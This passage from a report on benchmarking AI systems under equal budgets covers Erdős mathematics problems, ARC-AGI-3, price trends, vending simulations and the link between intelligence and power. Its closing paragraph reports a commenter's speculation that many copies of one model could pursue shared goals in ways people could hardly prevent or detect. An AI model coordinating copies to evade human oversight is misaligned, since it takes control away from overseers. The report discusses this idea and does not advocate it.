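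All three treat computation as free, so an agent would not score lower under any of them for spending $3,000 on a problem that another agent solved for $300.

### Mathematics with a spending limit

Some recent tests give every model the same budget. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check the proof. Every model gets one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time.

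Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the first results. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ran five models. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, solved two problems, and the other four solved none. A score of two against zero could easily be luck. If two equally good models had solved two problems between them, the same model would have solved both about half the time. But Epoch AI also made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the set-up. Across all attempts it solved five problems:

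| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, so its original score wasn't luck. Each success on the other three problems cost more than $300, so the benchmark's limit would have stopped it.

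The figure of five depends on repeated attempts as well as larger ones. If we take the success rates at face value, one well-funded attempt at each of these problems would solve 1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/3 of them on average, or about 3.2. This estimate is rough because the samples are tiny and the set-ups varied, but it suggests that Astra's score rises slowly with the budget. Astra leads at $300, but Epoch AI reports no such extra attempts for the other four models, so we can't tell whether its lead would grow or shrink at $3,000.

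The costs in the table also exclude failed attempts. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi similarly points out that the $2,000 price given for one result omits the failed attempts and the cost of developing the model. The article also quotes the statistician Nate Silver, who wonders what human mathematicians would have proved with the same resources and strong incentives. This is the right comparison for judging whether Astra is better at mathematics than they are, but nobody has made it.

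*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI's web page for the benchmark, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by people or AI systems by 29 October 2026. Many of those solutions were among the over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. To put OpenAI's result on the same curve as Astra's two, we would need to know what OpenAI spent, including on the problems it failed to solve.

A limit in dollars also makes the score depend on prices. Epoch AI counts spending at each developer's standard rates. If a developer halved its prices, the same model could do twice as much work within $300 and might score higher.

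### Memory, tools and time

ARC-AGI-3 places an AI in unfamiliar, game-like environments where it must work out what to do. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for Astra using the Provider Adapter harness, the software that connected the model to the test. The harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, so Astra could reuse its earlier work.

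Under the rule in the previous section, this memory is part of the endowment if we could give it to a rival. If rivals can have something equivalent, a fair comparison gives it to every agent or to none. If it works only with OpenAI's models, it is arguably part of Astra. Either way, anyone who compares Astra's results with those of a model without such a memory is comparing agents with different starting resources.

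ARC Prize compares Astra with people by the number of actions each takes. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many per level on average. The number of actions is close to what Chollet calls experience, but it leaves out computing and energy, so Astra's measured lead over people is only in actions.

Tools can matter more than extra tries. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* tested an earlier generation of models on different mathematics problems. GPT-5 solved 46 per cent of the problems at least once in 32 runs, including only one that no other model solved. ChatGPT Agent solved 49 per cent in 16 runs, including 14 that no other model solved. Epoch AI thinks this is because ChatGPT Agent was the only model with web search, so its lead may be due more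 to search than to the model's own ability.

Sometimes two results are enough to rank two models over a range of budgets. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports simulated results on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Astra scored 72.6 per cent at about 40 minutes per task, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent at about 75 minutes. If extra time never lowers a score, Sol would score at most 65.7 per cent with a shorter deadline and Astra at least 72.6 per cent with a longer one, so Astra would be ahead at every deadline from about 40 to 75 minutes. The figures are the developer's own and don't cover deadlines outside that range. They also measure time rather than money, so Astra might be faster because it uses more hardware.

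### How much performance a fixed sum buys

Many benchmark results come without a fixed budget, which makes progress over time hard to interpret. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined test results with prices from April 2024 to November 2025, and found that the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Over the same period, the price of running the best available model on a test rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the best models had become larger and spent longer reasoning.

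Comparing last year's best model with this year's usually means comparing models with different budgets. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, performance improved only about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues held cost constant. Holding cost constant made much less difference on their mathematics and programming tests.

They also found a real example of crossing curves. On GPQA-Diamond in November 2025, models with openly available weights gave the best results at most low and medium prices, while the lowest error rates mostly came from closed models at higher prices. Whether closed models were better therefore depended largely on the buyer's budget.

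These rates are uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses one of the estimates but warns that it rests on two benchmarks and a few open models over a short period. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimates that the list price per token (a unit of text, roughly a short word) at constant capability fell by about 40 per cent a year from January 2025 to July 2026. That is much slower than a fivefold fall, which is 80 per cent. The studies measure different things, as Gundlach and colleagues mainly follow the models that offer the best value on a particular test, while Zhu follows list prices across the whole market. Zhu could not establish any decline in the price of a completed task, which is closer to what an agent's budget buys.

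We may have good evidence that one model is more capable than another but very poor evidence of how much more capable it is. In Zhu's checks, six of the benchmarks behind the capability scale showed signs that models had seen the questions in training. Removing those benchmarks barely changed the ranking of models (the correlation was 0.998), but it greatly reduced the estimated fall in prices under two of the three statistical methods, because the distances between models had changed.

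### Tests that count what an agent ends up with

A business simulation comes close to a direct test of how well an agent turns resources into more resources. Every agent gets the same starting resources and the same amount of time, and the score depends on what it has at the end. Since making money is the assigned task, we don't have to guess whether the agent was trying to do it. The remaining difficulty is separating skill from luck.

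Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) has a language model operate a simulated vending machine, and results can vary widely between runs of the same model. In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, managed the business well and ordered new products from suppliers. In its shortest run, it couldn't get stock into the machine. It looked for a support team that didn't exist, emailed an imaginary executive team about the collapse of the business, and announced that the business had closed. When charges continued, it emailed to protest about unauthorised fees.

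With differences this large, a ranking based on a few runs can easily be wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model averages $2,000 and another $1,500, and that each model's runs typically vary by $1,500 around its average. If each model gets five runs, the worse one will finish ahead about 30 per cent of the time. Each model would need about 72 runs to make the true gap twice its standard error.

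Later tests are more complicated. MerchantBench covers online selling with feedback that arrives after varying delays, and E-Commerce Bench involves several stores that share their stock. *AutoVend* (2026) extends the vending business to a network of machines. Goods in the central warehouse earn nothing until they reach a machine, and every restocking visit costs money. Four of the five language-model agents tested did worse than a program that followed fixed rules for managing stock.

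This kind of baseline serves the same purpose as brute-force search does when optimisation power is measured in bits. Without it, an agent that doubled its money would look skilful even if demand was so strong that almost any seller would have done the same. The result also depends on which tasks are included, because the rule-based program could not write an email or attempt an Erdős problem.

Luck is an even larger problem in live trading contests, which give every entrant the same stake and compare their balances at the end. If two traders' returns typically vary by 40 percentage points a year, and skill gives one of them an extra 10 points a year on average, the skilled trader's expected lead after three months is 2.5 points. Over the same period, luck typically moves the gap between them by about 28 points, so the skilled trader will be ahead about 54 per cent of the time. The contest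 would have to last about 87 years to give the skilled trader a 95 per cent chance of being ahead.

Running more copies of each trader wouldn't help as much as it does in a simulation, because all of them would face the same market. If prices happen to rise, every copy of a trader that tends to bet on rising prices will do well. A better test would use many separate periods whose prices the traders can't remember.

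These comparisons should also count the cost of each agent's own computing. If one agent ends $300 ahead of another but used computing that cost $400 more to decide what to sell, its owner would have been $100 better off with the other agent.

### People, institutions and authority

A drug company can develop a medicine that no individual could, but it starts with laboratories, patents and thousands of staff. If we gave one person the same money, that person would hire scientists, and we would be comparing two institutions. The useful comparison is between what the company achieves and what the person could build and achieve with equal funds by the same date. The answer will often depend on the budget. For a task with a budget of one afternoon's wages, a competent person may well do better than a company, because the company's staff have to coordinate before they start.

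In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recounts a deeper objection, which someone raised in conversation after he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. By that definition, the person replied, Donald Trump would be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel accepts the criticism and adds that the definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. He thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together, and that Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard his government as legitimate.

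The objection succeeds against any measure that looks only at results, but not against one that states the starting endowment, because much of what Patel calls authority is a resource. A head of government can order officials to build a dam or a railway, but the same officials can't spend the same hours on both. If we measure from when Stalin already controlled the Soviet state, that control is part of his endowment, and we should compare him with what others would have achieved from the same position. If we measure from when he was a young revolutionary, his rise counts as an achievement, though some of it may still have been luck, since somebody was likely to win, as in the example of the 1,024 gamblers.

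Trust fits the definition of a resource less neatly. A favour is gone once someone has called it in, but a merchant can rely on a reputation for honesty in ten deals at once and improve it by doing so. To that extent trust is more like know-how, and we should state it alongside the endowment, as we should an agent's initial knowledge.

Comparing people is also difficult in practice because we can't give them the same legitimacy, whereas we can give two programs $300 each. Successive holders of one office come closest to equal legitimacy, but they face different events and bring different reputations. The measure is still meaningful in such cases, though nobody may be able to calculate it with any confidence.

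Patel also warns against inferring power from technical ability. Physicists don't run the world, and developers train current AI systems mainly on valuable tasks such as programming, which Patel thinks has little to do with gaining power. In this report's terms, winning authority is a separate task with its own performance curve, and a high score on Erdős problems is weak evidence of how well a system would do at it.

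The same post contrasts individuals with groups. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but a country with many people like him could build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary commerce, rather than one AI to outthink everyone. Trevithick's score also depends heavily on the goal he is measured against. He did badly if he mainly wanted wealth, but very well if he wanted better engines to exist.

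A commenter replied that this contrast is weaker for AI, because one model can run as thousands of nearly identical copies. Such a group could combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's and pursue shared goals in ways that people would find hard to prevent or even detect. The number of copies depends on the available computing, so in a comparison the copies count as part of the starting resources. One copy and ten thousand copies are points on the same performance curve, and tests of one copy don't show how steeply that curve rises or whether people would give the copies the authority that Patel considers essential.
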